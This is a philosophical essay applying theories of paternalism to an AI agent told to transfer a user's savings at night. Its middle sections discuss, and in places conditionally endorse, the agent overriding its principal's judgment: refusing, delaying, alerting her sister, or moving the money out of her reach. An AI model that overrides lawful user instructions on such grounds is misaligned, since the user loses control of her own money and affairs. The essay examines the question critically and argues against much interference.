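# Soft paternalism, hypothetical consent and Ulysses contracts as justifications for AI intervention

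## Paternalism, autonomy and consent

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or replacing their judgement with someone else's, for their own good and without their consent. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have argued since at least the middle of the nineteenth century about when such conduct is justified, mostly with states, doctors and families in mind. The question now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as paying bills on a user's instruction, because an agent that can act for a person can also refuse, stall or do something else. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI meant to support human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist users' stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good.

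Suppose that at 3 a.m. a woman called Mara tells her AI agent, which can make transfers from her account in seconds, to move her savings of 40,000 pounds into a friend's restaurant. She may not know that the restaurant is behind on its rent. She may be having a manic episode, with elation, little sleep and lavish spending. She may know all about the restaurant and be reckless. Or she may have told the agent months ago never to move large sums at night, whatever she said at the time. Her order is worded the same way in each case. The choice is what philosophers call self-regarding, meaning that its risks fall mainly on the person who makes it.

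### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against paternalism. Mill held that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, not to make that person better off or happier. Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Paternalism* (1972) that this combines two principles: preventing harm to others is sometimes enough to justify compulsion, and a person's own good never is. Mara's agent would breach the second principle.

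Dworkin found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that compelling people for their own good tends to do more harm than good. Ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their own lives go, while outsiders rely on general assumptions that they easily misapply to the individual. Dworkin noted that this argument can only support a presumption against paternalism, because it depends on the facts, and the facts sometimes favor compulsion. The second argument, that choosing for oneself is part of being a person and is good whether or not one chooses wisely, does not have this weakness.

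The difference matters more for software than it did for Victorian magistrates. An agent with ten years of Mara's bank statements and messages may have better information about her circumstances than any official could, and on some points better information than Mara has in mind at 3 a.m. This better information weakens the calculation but does not affect the second argument.

Mill did allow force in one kind of case. If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is possible and not certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is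 a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

Mara's transfer is a poor match for Mill's bridge case. Restaurants often fail, but nobody has established that this one will, and the agent has time to warn her before the payment goes through. Mill's view would require the agent to warn her and allow it to do nothing more, except perhaps in the version where she is manic. Somebody would then have to determine whether she is manic or reckless, and her typed order is the same in both versions.

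### Dworkin's three conditions

In 1972 Dworkin defined paternalism, roughly, as interference with liberty of action. The later definition, in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paternalism*, is broader. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three things hold:

1. Doing or omitting Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X's only reason is a belief that this will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

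The second condition can be met even if Y has not refused. Y may not know that anything is happening, as when an agent leaves an option off a list without telling Y. The third condition concerns what X believes, so blocking Mara's payment can be paternalistic even if it does her no good.

The word "only" makes mixed motives difficult to classify. If a company has its agent refuse large night-time transfers partly to protect Mara and partly to protect itself from lawsuits, it is hard to say how much benevolence makes the refusal paternalistic. Kalle Grill (2012), in an encyclopedia article also called *Paternalism*, describes a way to avoid this problem by examining each reason separately instead of labelling the action. We can then ask whether Mara's own good counts as a reason for blocking her payment. The company's fear of lawsuits needs a separate justification that doesn't rely on concern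 for her.

Grill also distinguishes two forms of interference. Restriction of choice removes an option, as when an agent locks the account. Substitution of judgement means deciding in the person's place, as when the agent receives an order about a restaurant and buys a savings bond instead.

### Two senses of autonomy

Dworkin's first condition mentions autonomy, a word with two senses, and an act can offend against autonomy in one sense but not the other. David Enoch (2017) 
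separates the two with an example in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass the salt. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, although she threatens none of his deep commitments. Autonomy in this sense is sovereignty, a person's right to decide matters within their own life, whether or not they decide well.

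Enoch calls the other value non-alienation. It means living by one's own commitments, and an intervention damages it by forcing a person to depart from them.

The two kinds of autonomy can conflict over a single bank transfer. Suppose Mara has spent twenty years saving for security and regards her night-time enthusiasms as an affliction. Making the payment respects her sovereignty but harms the life she has been trying to lead, while blocking it does the reverse. Enoch leaves open whether one of these values is more basic than the other. So a claim that an AI "respects autonomy" by intervening is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

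Three defences try to reconcile interference with autonomy. The first is what Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism. If Mara's order is not voluntary enough, because she is manic or has a fact wrong, then stopping it overrides no real choice of hers (hard paternalism would override voluntary choices too). The second applies if she would agree to the interference on learning the facts, or will be glad of it by the weekend (Dworkin's "future-oriented consent"). The agent is then following her will, though not the will she is expressing now. The third applies if she asked in advance for her later orders to be refused, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. An agent that refuses those orders is following her earlier instruction.

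### Degrees of intervention

An agent could respond to Mara's order in at least six ways that fall between obeying and overriding it. Talk of "overriding" a user obscures these options by suggesting that an agent either obeys or doesn't. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, criticises existing alignment methods for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leaving the responses in between largely unspecified.

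1. Inform: the agent tells her about the unpaid rent and makes the transfer.
2. Ask for confirmation: the agent makes the transfer once she has repeated the order.
3. Delay: the agent schedules the transfer for 9 a.m., and she cannot bring it forward.
4. Decline to help: the agent does not make the transfer, and she remains free to make it some other way.
5. Alert someone: the agent writes to her sister or her bank.
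6. Act against the instruction: the agent moves the money into an account she can't reach, or cancels a payment she has made herself.

Informing is the easiest of these to justify. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, since the buyer cannot wish not to know what the bottle contains, and Dworkin likewise did not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic. Confirmation and delay are harder to justify because they impose a burden. Mill argued that a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to obtain differs from prohibition only in degree. Similarly, a delay until nine amounts to a refusal if the friend's offer closes at eight.

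The list also does not run strictly from mild to severe. An alert to her sister leaves Mara free to pay, but it discloses her finances, and perhaps her illness, to someone she did not choose to tell. She might well prefer a flat refusal. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* sets four conditions for benevolent interference. The person must face a substantial and preventable harm, interfering must very probably prevent it, the benefits must outweigh the risks, and the interference must take the least restrictive form that will work. Many people would accept the last condition, but Mara's case complicates it, because which form restricts her least depends partly on what she minds.

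### Whether declining to help is interference

Refusal is the hardest of the six to classify because it seems to leave Mara where she was. She can still open her banking app. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, and so does the one in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. But an omission must still interfere with something to count as paternalism.

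Dworkin tests the limits of the concept of paternalism with two cases. In the first, a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. In the second, a wife hides her sleeping pills from her husband because he may be suicidal. Dworkin leaves open whether this interferes with the husband's liberty or autonomy.

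The father withholds his own money and the wife her own pills, but Mara's agent withholds access to Mara's money. That puts it closer to Enoch's daughter, who was holding the salt, not just failing to fetch it. How close depends on whether Mara has other ways into the account. If the agent is one of three, its refusal delays her by two minutes. If she can't see well enough to use the app and relies on the agent for all her banking, its refusal cuts off her access to her money.

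A human friend could reply that he may withhold his help, since Mara has a right to her savings but not to his time. An AI agent probably cannot give the same defence. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes agents that serve as a client's representative from agents that serve as tools. A tool has no time of its own to withhold. A representative has duties to the client, and should at least hand the matter back promptly if it will not carry out a lawful instruction. The company that sells the agent does have a claim of its own, because it may decide which services to offer. That is a good reason to publish the limit before Mara signs up, but it has nothing to do with her welfare.

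Nicolas Cornell argued in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person cannot judge well for herself. He did not locate the wrong in coercion or motive. On that view, an AI that says "I won't do this, for your own good" acts objectionably even if the user can easily open her banking app and do it herself. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), which sets out how an AI should behave, similarly describes withholding help on the assumption that people can't handle it as disrespectful and usually mistaken. It says the model should make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice.

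Cornell's theory probably counts too much as paternalism if it is taken as a complete account, since a tactless warning can be as insulting as a locked account. Still, it fits Grill's second form of interference. An agent that declines for Mara's own good substitutes its judgement for hers, which is paternalistic even when she can bypass the agent. When she can't, it also restricts her liberty. An agent that declines because the restaurant is laundering money is not acting paternalistically.

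### Whether an AI can be the paternalist

The discussion so far treats the agent as the party that interferes. In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Michael Kühler (2021) argued that software can itself be the paternalist, though one could object that it has no concern for anybody's good and that the paternalist must be whoever built it. He applied Dworkin's definition step by step to apps that learn from a user's health data and then steer the user towards healthier behaviour.

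A paternalist must act intentionally. An app has no intentions, but its behaviour is goal-oriented, and Kühler proposed revising the definition so that this is enough. A paternalist must also have some notion of the other person's good. An app has none, but it behaves as if it did, because it measures the user against a computable pattern of health. Kühler conceded that programmers supply this pattern. He found interference easy to establish, since a car could detect that its driver is drunk and refuse to start, and a meal-planning app can leave foods out of its suggestions. The last condition is that the person has not consented, and the user seems to have consented by installing the app. Kühler replied that general consent to an app does not cover each particular influence, least of all those the user doesn't know about. You might invite a friend to advise you on everything and still object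 if you found that the friend had hidden a good option from you.

He responded with an analogy to the suggestion that the real paternalist is some company behind the app. When parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the parents may be the ultimate paternalists, but the older child who interferes is one too.

Other works attribute the paternalism to people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses "machine paternalism" to describe a system that relies on its programmers' values and ignores the patient's. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by length of life rather than quality of life. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), the paternalist is the person who designs or buys the system, such as a relative who installs a monitor that reports on someone's health and safety. Bjørn Hofmann takes an intermediate position in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic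 paternalism* (2026). He writes that algorithmic paternalism apparently has no *pater*, no intentional agent behind it, but that the traditional categories still apply to what the systems do.

The sibling analogy is weaker than Kühler needs, because an older child has intentions and some idea of what is good for the younger one, the two features his revisions removed. The analogy still supports a point about discretion. If a developer writes a rule that blocks every transfer above 10,000 pounds between midnight and six, the developer has made the decision about Mara, and the software only carries it out. If the developer instead instructs a language model to respect users' choices unless they seem unwell, nobody at the company has decided anything about Mara. The model produces the judgement that she is manic, or merely reckless, and that judgement can be wrong in ways the developer neither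 chose nor foresaw. Whether we call this paternalism by the AI or by the company through the AI, both the instruction and its application to Mara need justification, and a good defence of the instruction does not justify applying it to her.

Kühler himself doubted that applying the idea would go well, because he found it hard to imagine how a health app would check whether a user's decision was autonomous enough. Hofmann answered that an AI system can test whether people have understood the key facts before it allows a choice. Such a test would catch Mara if she didn't know about the rent, but if she were manic, she might still answer every question correctly.

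## Feinberg's soft and hard paternalism

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out in detail when a choice is too flawed to count as the chooser's own. He published a first version in the 1971 essay *Legal Paternalism*, later reprinted in his *Social Philosophy*. A much longer version followed in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his treatise on what the state may make a crime. Most of his examples involve lawmakers, police officers and doctors, but he thought private people could act on the same principle. For example, he thought the law should not treat a bystander as a criminal for restraining someone who is attempting suicide in an obviously deranged state.

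Hard paternalism, in Feinberg's terms, allows the state to protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism allows it to prevent harmful self-regarding conduct only when that conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. So a soft paternalist who stops Mara's payment has to point to something about her state of mind or what she knows, not just to the restaurant being a bad investment.

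Feinberg sorted risky choices by whether the risk is reasonable and whether the person takes it voluntarily. Soft and hard paternalism differ on only one of the four combinations, an unreasonable risk taken voluntarily.

| Choice | Example | Hard paternalist | Soft paternalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and voluntary | Crossing a street | Allows it | Allows it |
| Reasonable but not voluntary | A drunk man ordering a ham sandwich | Allows it | Allows it |
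| Unreasonable but voluntary | Smoking, perhaps | Stops it | Allows it |
| Unreasonable and not voluntary | Speeding while drunk on an empty private road | Stops it | Stops it |

The "perhaps" is there because some people doubt that anyone can voluntarily take an unreasonable risk, and suspect that a person who does so must be ill or confused. Feinberg replied that this fails to distinguish irrational choices from unreasonable ones. In his usage, an irrational choice comes from a gross failure of the mind, such as a delusion, and is not really the person's own. An unreasonable choice is one we would not make in the chooser's place, because we would weigh things differently. Feinberg thought it unreasonable to smoke or to leave a seat belt undone, and he noted that thousands of entirely rational people disagree with him.

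A man who gets a terrible hangover because he lost count of his drinks has made a mistake, and his choice was less than fully voluntary, whereas a man who thinks the evening was worth the hangover has made no mistake. Feinberg applied the same reasoning to gamblers and adventurers who prefer a short, exciting life to a long and careful one. If that preference is genuine, forcing them to be prudent denies their autonomy altogether, even though an economist may call them less than rational.

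### The five conditions

*Harm to Self* contains a model of a perfectly voluntary choice. It has five conditions:

1. The chooser is competent. This rules out infants, people in a coma, people with severe intellectual disabilities, and people who are insane in the sense of being deluded or disoriented.
2. The chooser is not under coercion or duress. Besides threats from other people, Feinberg included natural dangers that force a choice between evils, offers that amount to coercion, and the pressure that a hard bargainer can put on someone in a weaker position.
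3. Nobody is manipulating the chooser by subtler means. Feinberg's examples are subliminal suggestion, post-hypnotic suggestion and teaching people in their sleep.
4. The choice does not result from ignorance or a mistaken belief, whether about the present facts or about the likely consequences of each option.
5. No temporary circumstance is distorting the choice. Feinberg's list here is long: impulse, fatigue, agitation, passions such as rage, moods such as depression or mania, alcohol and other drugs, pain, neurotic compulsion and severe time pressure.

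On the fourth condition, Feinberg followed Aristotle in distinguishing a choice made in ignorance from one made *because of* ignorance. If Mara hasn't heard about the unpaid rent but would invest anyway, her ignorance doesn't affect her choice. Usually, though, nobody can be sure she would still invest until she hears about the rent.

### Why a choice need only be voluntary enough

Hardly anyone meets all five conditions at once, and Feinberg did not think they should have to. If we applied them strictly, nobody with a headache could voluntarily take an aspirin, because the conditions rule out pain. Sex would be nonvoluntary whenever people felt passion, and every losing bet would be nonvoluntary because the gambler was wrong about the result.

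In 1971, Feinberg modelled voluntariness on what Aristotle called deliberate choice, which requires time, information, a clear head and highly developed powers of reasoning. By 1986 he had concluded that this standard was too high, because so few choices would meet it that soft paternalists would interfere nearly as often as hard ones. Aristotle's looser notion of a voluntary act was too broad, since it covers the acts of drunkards, infants, and a man who obeys a tyrant to save his parents and children. Feinberg therefore gave up on a single fixed standard. He held instead that a choice is safe from interference if it is voluntary enough, and that the degree of voluntariness required depends on what is at stake.

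Feinberg's first rule of thumb is that riskier conduct must be more voluntary, where risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If you see someone putting cherry jam on toast in the belief that it is strawberry, you may tell them, but you may not grab the knife. If they are pouring arsenic on their eggs, you must step in and find out whether they know what it is. Feinberg would accept less voluntariness when the chance of serious injury is 20% than when it is 50%.

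His second rule is that irreversible harm, such as death, calls for a higher standard of voluntariness, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the choice was voluntary. Even when the harm is death, the two rules can support different standards. An old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness may lose little by dying, so Feinberg would accept a less perfectly voluntary choice from that patient than from a depressed young person.

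Addiction can also be practically irreversible, and Feinberg used it to show how much knowledge a high standard of voluntariness may demand. Someone who starts taking heroin believing he can stay on a small, steady dose does not know what he is risking. Someone else may recite the dangers without fully grasping them. Feinberg suggested that such a person might talk to advanced addicts where they live. If he still wants the drug after that, and fully grasps the danger, his choice is voluntary even by the higher standard.

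Whether a choice counts as voluntary also depends on the background we judge it against. Feinberg imagined a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can go free in a year if he spends that year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with a free person, he is under enormous pressure to accept. If we take prison life as given, his consent can still be voluntary, as long as nobody has drugged him, threatened him or lied to him about the danger. Feinberg thought the right comparison depends on why we are asking.

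Feinberg would not let us raise the standard of voluntariness merely because we think the person's goal is not worth the risk, since that would put our values in place of theirs. If they don't know about a safer way to reach the same goal, we can tell them, because ignorance affects how voluntary their choice is. If they still prefer the dangerous way, even for reasons they can't explain, we must let them take it, unless the preference is so bizarre that it suggests insanity.

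### The presumption about strange and dangerous choices

Some acts are so strange and harmful that hardly anyone chooses them voluntarily. Feinberg described a man who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A police officer, or anyone else, may use force to stop him, on the presumption that he is mistaken, compelled or out of his mind. Evidence can overturn the presumption. Feinberg imagined an official tribunal that would ask only whether the choice was the man's own, not whether it was wise. Giving a reason, even a bad one, would help him if it made his act easier to understand.

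In 1971 Feinberg wrote that the man would have to prove that he was calm, competent and free, but wondered whether this was too much to ask. By 1986 he had dropped the requirement. He now thought that the tribunal should investigate the facts itself, and that the presumption should make it more careful about evidence without raising the degree of voluntariness required.

Feinberg also narrowed the range of cases in which he presumed that a choice was nonvoluntary. In 1971 he presumed this of a wish to commit suicide until evidence showed otherwise. By 1986 he thought that people kill themselves for such varied reasons that the intention alone is not reliable evidence of whether the choice is voluntary. He kept the presumption for certain kinds of self-mutilation that psychiatrists associate with psychosis, and for things people do far more often by mistake than on purpose, such as walking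 onto Mill's unsafe bridge. In other cases an official may still stop someone and ask questions, but only because the possible harm is so large or so final.

### The patient who asks for a harmful drug

Feinberg tested these ideas on a patient who asks his doctor for a drug. The doctor refuses because the drug will physically harm the patient, and Feinberg considered three replies the patient might make.

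In the first case, the patient says that the doctor is wrong and the drug is harmless. Feinberg thought the state should back the doctor, because this is a question of medical fact. A patient who takes a harmful drug believing it is harmless is not choosing to harm himself, so refusing him the drug protects him from his own ignorance. In 1986 Feinberg added that the word "harm" can conceal a value judgement. A mystic might use a drug to enter trances, know that it damages his liver, and regard physical health as a distraction. The law usually has to be too general to make an exception for him, but Feinberg liked the idea of a special board to hear such cases.

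In the second case, the patient agrees that the drug will harm him and says that this is why he wants it. He has the facts right, but his wish is so unusual that we may presume his judgement is impaired. If nobody can find any sign of derangement, illness, severe depression or agitation, and he convinces an impartial panel that his choice is voluntary, the state must stop interfering. Feinberg thought this unlikely.

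In the third reply, the patient accepts the harm in exchange for a great deal of pleasure. Feinberg found this reply the most troublesome because it may express a considered philosophy of life, and a government with the power to declare such philosophies sick would misuse that power. His answer depends on the drug. If it gives an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violently painful death, the exchange is so bad that we may presume the choice is nonvoluntary. We may not presume this if the drug resembles tobacco, which carries a grave risk of cancer or heart disease after decades of heavy use, because many rational people accept that risk.

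Feinberg would let the state constantly confront smokers with the medical facts, and perhaps tax smoking to make it less attractive, but not ban it. He was more permissive about such taxes than Mill was.

A patient's unwise choice can therefore be evidence about his state of mind, but it is never a sufficient reason to stop him. Several critics doubt that soft paternalists can use the choice as evidence without also treating it as a sufficient reason. One of them, Thaddeus Pope, argued in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005) that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

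### Three versions of Mara

Mara's payment would use up her savings, and money is hard to recover from a failing restaurant. Feinberg's first two rules therefore require a fairly high standard, though not as high as for a decision to die. His presumption doesn't apply, because plenty of people knowingly put money into a friend's business. Her agent may question her because the sum is large and the payment hard to reverse, but it has no reason to assume she is unwell.

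If Mara doesn't know about the unpaid rent, she may fail the fourth condition. The agent can find out by telling her. If she drops the plan, the agent has prevented a payment she would have made only by mistake. If she still wants to go ahead, ignorance of the rent no longer counts against her choice. The intervention need only last until she reads the message and replies.

If Mara is manic, information alone may not help. Feinberg listed mania among the moods that distort a choice, and if she is also deluded, she fails the competence condition too. He discussed a similar case in which a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to a dangerous proposal. Others may delay the arrangement until the next morning. If he agrees again when he is sober and knows the facts, they have no further grounds for stopping him.

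A night's delay is a good test for drunkenness, which wears off, but a poor one for mania, which can last for weeks. If Mara is manic, she might repeat her order just as cheerfully the next morning. Feinberg's view allows the restraint to continue while her choice remains nonvoluntary, but someone has to establish that it is, and an agent can't do that by postponing the payment until she gives a different answer. Whether software could recognise mania from her messages is a separate problem. Even if she is manic, the agent should not block a harmless purchase, such as a takeaway meal.

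Reckless Mara knows all about the restaurant and cares more about her friend's dream than about her own security. She may be tired, and her friend's eight o'clock deadline puts her under time pressure, so her choice is not perfectly voluntary. The agent could ask a few questions to find out whether tiredness or haste is driving her choice. If neither is, her choice is voluntary enough that under soft paternalism the agent must pay, though a hard paternalist could still refuse.

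### The argument from sovereignty

Feinberg did not defend soft paternalism on the ground that it makes people better off. He appealed to the person's sovereignty. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent adult is sovereign over self-regarding choices.
2. A choice that is not voluntary enough is not an exercise of that sovereignty.
3. Therefore, preventing such a choice does not violate the person's sovereignty.

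The first premise rules out hard paternalism. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's explanation that the life a rash person endangers is "his life; it belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg thought that a person's right to choose takes precedence over their good when the two conflict, and that no violation of that right is trivial. Pope (2002) points out in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg later conceded, in the last volume of the treatise (1988), that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though very little.

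For the second premise, Feinberg described a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs. In a sudden frenzy, the man seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg thought we could stop him without opposing his real will, because choices like this are "the genuine choices of no one at all", as foreign to the man as another person's would be.

This argument is convincing for the man with the knife and for someone who mistakes arsenic for salt, but less so for choices that are only partly voluntary. Feinberg treats sovereignty as all-or-nothing, even though voluntariness comes in degrees. If Mara is mildly elated and a little tired when she decides to invest in the restaurant, it seems more accurate to say that she chose in a less than ideal state than that nobody chose at all. On that description, stopping her does interfere with a choice that is partly hers.

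Finding that a choice is nonvoluntary removes an objection to intervening, but the reason to intervene has to be a danger to the person. Feinberg insisted that even very nonvoluntary choices deserve protection when they are harmless, so nobody may stop a drunk man from walking home along a safe road.

The argument also does not fully justify temporary interventions. People who stop someone to check whether a choice is voluntary will sometimes stop a person whose choice is entirely voluntary. That person's sovereignty is at stake, and Feinberg had said that no violation of sovereignty is trivial. He recognised that someone could reject such checks altogether, and called this position hard anti-paternalism.

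Feinberg could answer that a person pouring arsenic on their eggs has almost certainly made a mistake, so stopping them probably does what they want. This answer is good when the presumption of a mistake applies, but it is weaker in Mara's case, where the agent has no statistics showing that such payments are usually mistakes. The better defence there is that a brief question interferes with her very little, while a mistaken payment could lose her everything. But this defence weighs her freedom against her welfare, which Feinberg was trying to avoid.

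### Whether soft paternalism is paternalism

Feinberg kept the name "soft paternalism" because other writers used it, but he objected that it was "really no kind of paternalism at all". He would have preferred "soft anti-paternalism", because the view forbids overriding a person's voluntary choices for their own good.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp argued that soft paternalism was only a version of the principle that we may prevent harm to others. Feinberg agreed about cases that involve a second person. If someone talks a drunk man into a dangerous deal, stopping the deal prevents one person from wronging another. But when a man is alone and about to poison himself by mistake, the threat comes from his own ignorance rather than from another person. Feinberg concluded that soft paternalism is a separate principle, though one that a liberal like Mill could accept.

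Stopping a manic Mara's payment still looks paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, since it meets all three of his conditions. Feinberg and Dworkin could agree that the interference is justified and disagree only about what to call it. Dworkin's wording has a practical advantage because it makes the interference harder to overlook. Feinberg's description fits only if Mara's choice really is nonvoluntary. If the agent mistakes reckless Mara for manic Mara and permanently blocks the payment, its action is hard paternalism, however careful it was, because it has overridden a voluntary choice for her own good.

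### When the intervener must step back

Once an inquiry shows that the choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg's view requires the intervener to let the person go ahead. The intervener may still think the choice foolish and say so, but may not keep interfering on the grounds that the person will probably regret the choice later. As Arneson explains, Feinberg's view gives authority to the person who is choosing now, so young people who voluntarily take up smoking are entitled to do it even if they know that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't.

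If the choice turns out to be nonvoluntary, the restraint may continue, but Feinberg thought the state should never punish people for endangering themselves nonvoluntarily. It could use other means, such as cancelling a contract or issuing a temporary order.

A temporary intervention also has to end while the person can still act on the choice. Mara's agent therefore has to question her at 3 a.m., well before her friend's offer closes. If her answers show that she knows about the rent and is thinking clearly, the agent has to make the payment.

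## Whether the voluntariness standard hides a judgement about the person's good

A soft paternalist has to judge Mara's state of mind without judging her investment. Suppose one observer would never invest in the restaurant and another admires her loyalty to her friend. If voluntariness is separate from the merits of the choice, the observers should be able to agree from the same evidence on whether she chose voluntarily. If they can't agree until they have settled whether the restaurant is worth the money, soft paternalism is only hard paternalism described in psychological terms. Jason Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, called the distinction between the two crucial to most anti-paternalist views but "surprisingly difficult to draw".

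### Deciding what counts as harm

Under Feinberg's rule for risky choices, a mildly elated Mara might be clear-headed enough to send her friend 400 pounds but not 40,000. To apply this rule, someone has to decide that losing 40,000 pounds would harm her seriously, and that is a judgement about her good.

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg denied that the rule was a compromise with hard paternalism. Soft paternalists, he wrote, want to prevent harm that people "have not truly chosen to suffer or to risk suffering", and they have more reason to check that the choice was voluntary when the harm is large. A bank similarly asks for more proof of identity before a larger withdrawal, though the amount has no bearing on who the customer is.

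The comparison is imperfect because Feinberg raised the required degree of voluntariness as well as the amount of evidence. Everyone might agree that Mara is mildly elated and still need to know how much she could lose before deciding whether she should be allowed to go ahead.

The intervener doesn't have to use a personal idea of harm, though. Arneson explains that Feinberg relied on what he called welfare interests, such as a minimum of health, money and physical security, which people need for almost any plan of life. Both observers can agree that losing all her savings would damage Mara's welfare interests. The approach fails for unusual people. If Mara were about to enter a convent and give away everything, losing the money might not harm her. An intervener who knew this could measure the loss by her own values. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein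 proposes a similar standard for nudges, which steer people while leaving them free to choose. He thinks nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

This objection makes the distinction less sharp but doesn't remove it. An intervener who misunderstands what Mara values may set the standard too high, but Feinberg's rule never requires anyone to decide whether helping a friend is worth 40,000 pounds.

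### Treating a bad choice as a symptom

Feinberg's presumption about very strange choices makes it easy to reason in a circle: nobody in her right mind would make this payment, so Mara isn't in her right mind, so her choice isn't voluntary. Feinberg insisted that "we must have other evidence of incapacitation to break the circle". An agent that finds the payment absurd may therefore check whether Mara has slept this week or whether her messages make sense. If it finds nothing unusual, it has no grounds for calling the choice nonvoluntary.

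Feinberg claimed that soft paternalism could justify every reasonable restriction, which would make hard paternalism superfluous. Pope was responding to this claim when he charged Feinberg with stretching soft paternalism. Feinberg's discussion of slavery contracts shows why someone might make that charge. He imagined a benevolent man who sells himself into slavery for ten million dollars, which the buyer pays in advance to a medical charity or a sick widow's children. Feinberg conceded that such a choice could be voluntary, and thought it no stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles. Yet he suggested that the state might presume every slavery contract to be nonvoluntary and hear no evidence to the contrary. He argued that tests of voluntariness are fallible, and that it is better to refuse a hundred people wrongly than to let one person become a slave by mistake. He also offered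 other grounds for the policy, including the ugliness of manhunts for runaways. But the presumption would still override the benevolent man's voluntary choice.

One defence is that the rule protects other people, and he loses out only as a side effect. Arneson tested this defence with laws that make people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Such a law protects walkers who would otherwise put on deer-colored coats without thinking about the danger, and it incidentally restricts daredevils who would take the risk knowingly. Arneson then supposed that everyone knows the danger, so that only daredevils are left, that they carry insurance for their injuries, and that the hunters who shoot them feel no remorse. He still found the law obviously sensible. Anyone who agrees with him must have been relying on hard paternalism all along.

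Arneson's method works for any restriction that someone defends as soft. We imagine that there are no nonvoluntary choosers and consider whether we would still want the restriction. Pope (2010) explains in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* that the answer matters because people who mistake hard paternalism for soft apply the wrong tests to it, and may approve a policy that they would have rejected if they had recognised it as hard.

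If an intervener infers that a choice is nonvoluntary solely because it is unwise, this does destroy the distinction, because the intervener can then override any choice they dislike enough. But Feinberg explicitly ruled out this misuse of his standard. Our two observers can still agree about how much Mara has slept, whatever they think of her choice.

### People who would rather not know

Hanna made a more damaging objection in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), a book arguing that nothing is distinctively wrong with paternalism. Feinberg opposed laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets, but he thought the state could require a safety course before issuing a licence. The course would include films of crashes, anatomy lessons, accident statistics and a written examination, and afterwards riders could ride without helmets. Andrew Cohen's review of the book sets out the dilemma Hanna found in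 this proposal, which arises when a rider wants neither the helmet nor the course. If the state may force the course on her because it is good for her, then it may sometimes override her wishes for her own good. If it may not, the course is itself impermissible hard paternalism, because it restricts her freedom to decide the conditions under which she chooses.

Mara could put her agent in the same position. Suppose she types, "Don't tell me about the accounts. I'm doing this to back a friend." If the agent tells her about the unpaid rent anyway, it overrides her decision to choose without that information. If it says nothing, she pays without knowing a fact that might have changed her mind.

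A soft paternalist could accept Mara's instruction, because she knows there may be bad news and has chosen to take that risk. Sunstein allows for such choices, pointing out that people also choose whether to make choices. If they would rather not, he thinks we should be inclined to respect that preference, and that doing so is not paternalistic. On this view, riders who calmly decline the safety course must get their licences without it.

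Accepting every such refusal is unattractive when the danger is death. Feinberg described a pedestrian who reads a sign saying that a bridge is unsafe, calls the warning a lie and perhaps a capitalist plot, and walks on. Arneson, in early work that Feinberg quotes, held that a factual mistake makes a choice nonvoluntary only if the person had no fair chance to avoid it, and the pedestrian had every chance. Feinberg would stop him anyway, because he has not chosen to fall. Feinberg made an exception only when the facts are in real doubt. He would stop an inventor from jumping off a tall building with cloth-wrapped iron wings strapped to his arms. But he would let a Dr. Brink, who has spent ten years developing plastic wings, make the jump, because nobody knows for sure that the wings will fail, even though most scientists expect them to.

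Feinberg compared a person's sovereignty to a nation's, but Arneson notes that a sovereign nation may base its policies on "dreams and delusions" without giving its neighbors a right to invade.

Hanna argues that Feinberg's reason for stopping the pedestrian would also justify stopping a smoker, whom Feinberg would leave alone, since the smoker does not choose to get cancer either, only to risk it. Feinberg can answer that the smoker has considered the real risk, while the pedestrian has considered an imaginary one. This answer works well for people who mistake arsenic for salt and fairly well for the pedestrian, but not for someone who knows she is missing information and calmly declines to hear it.

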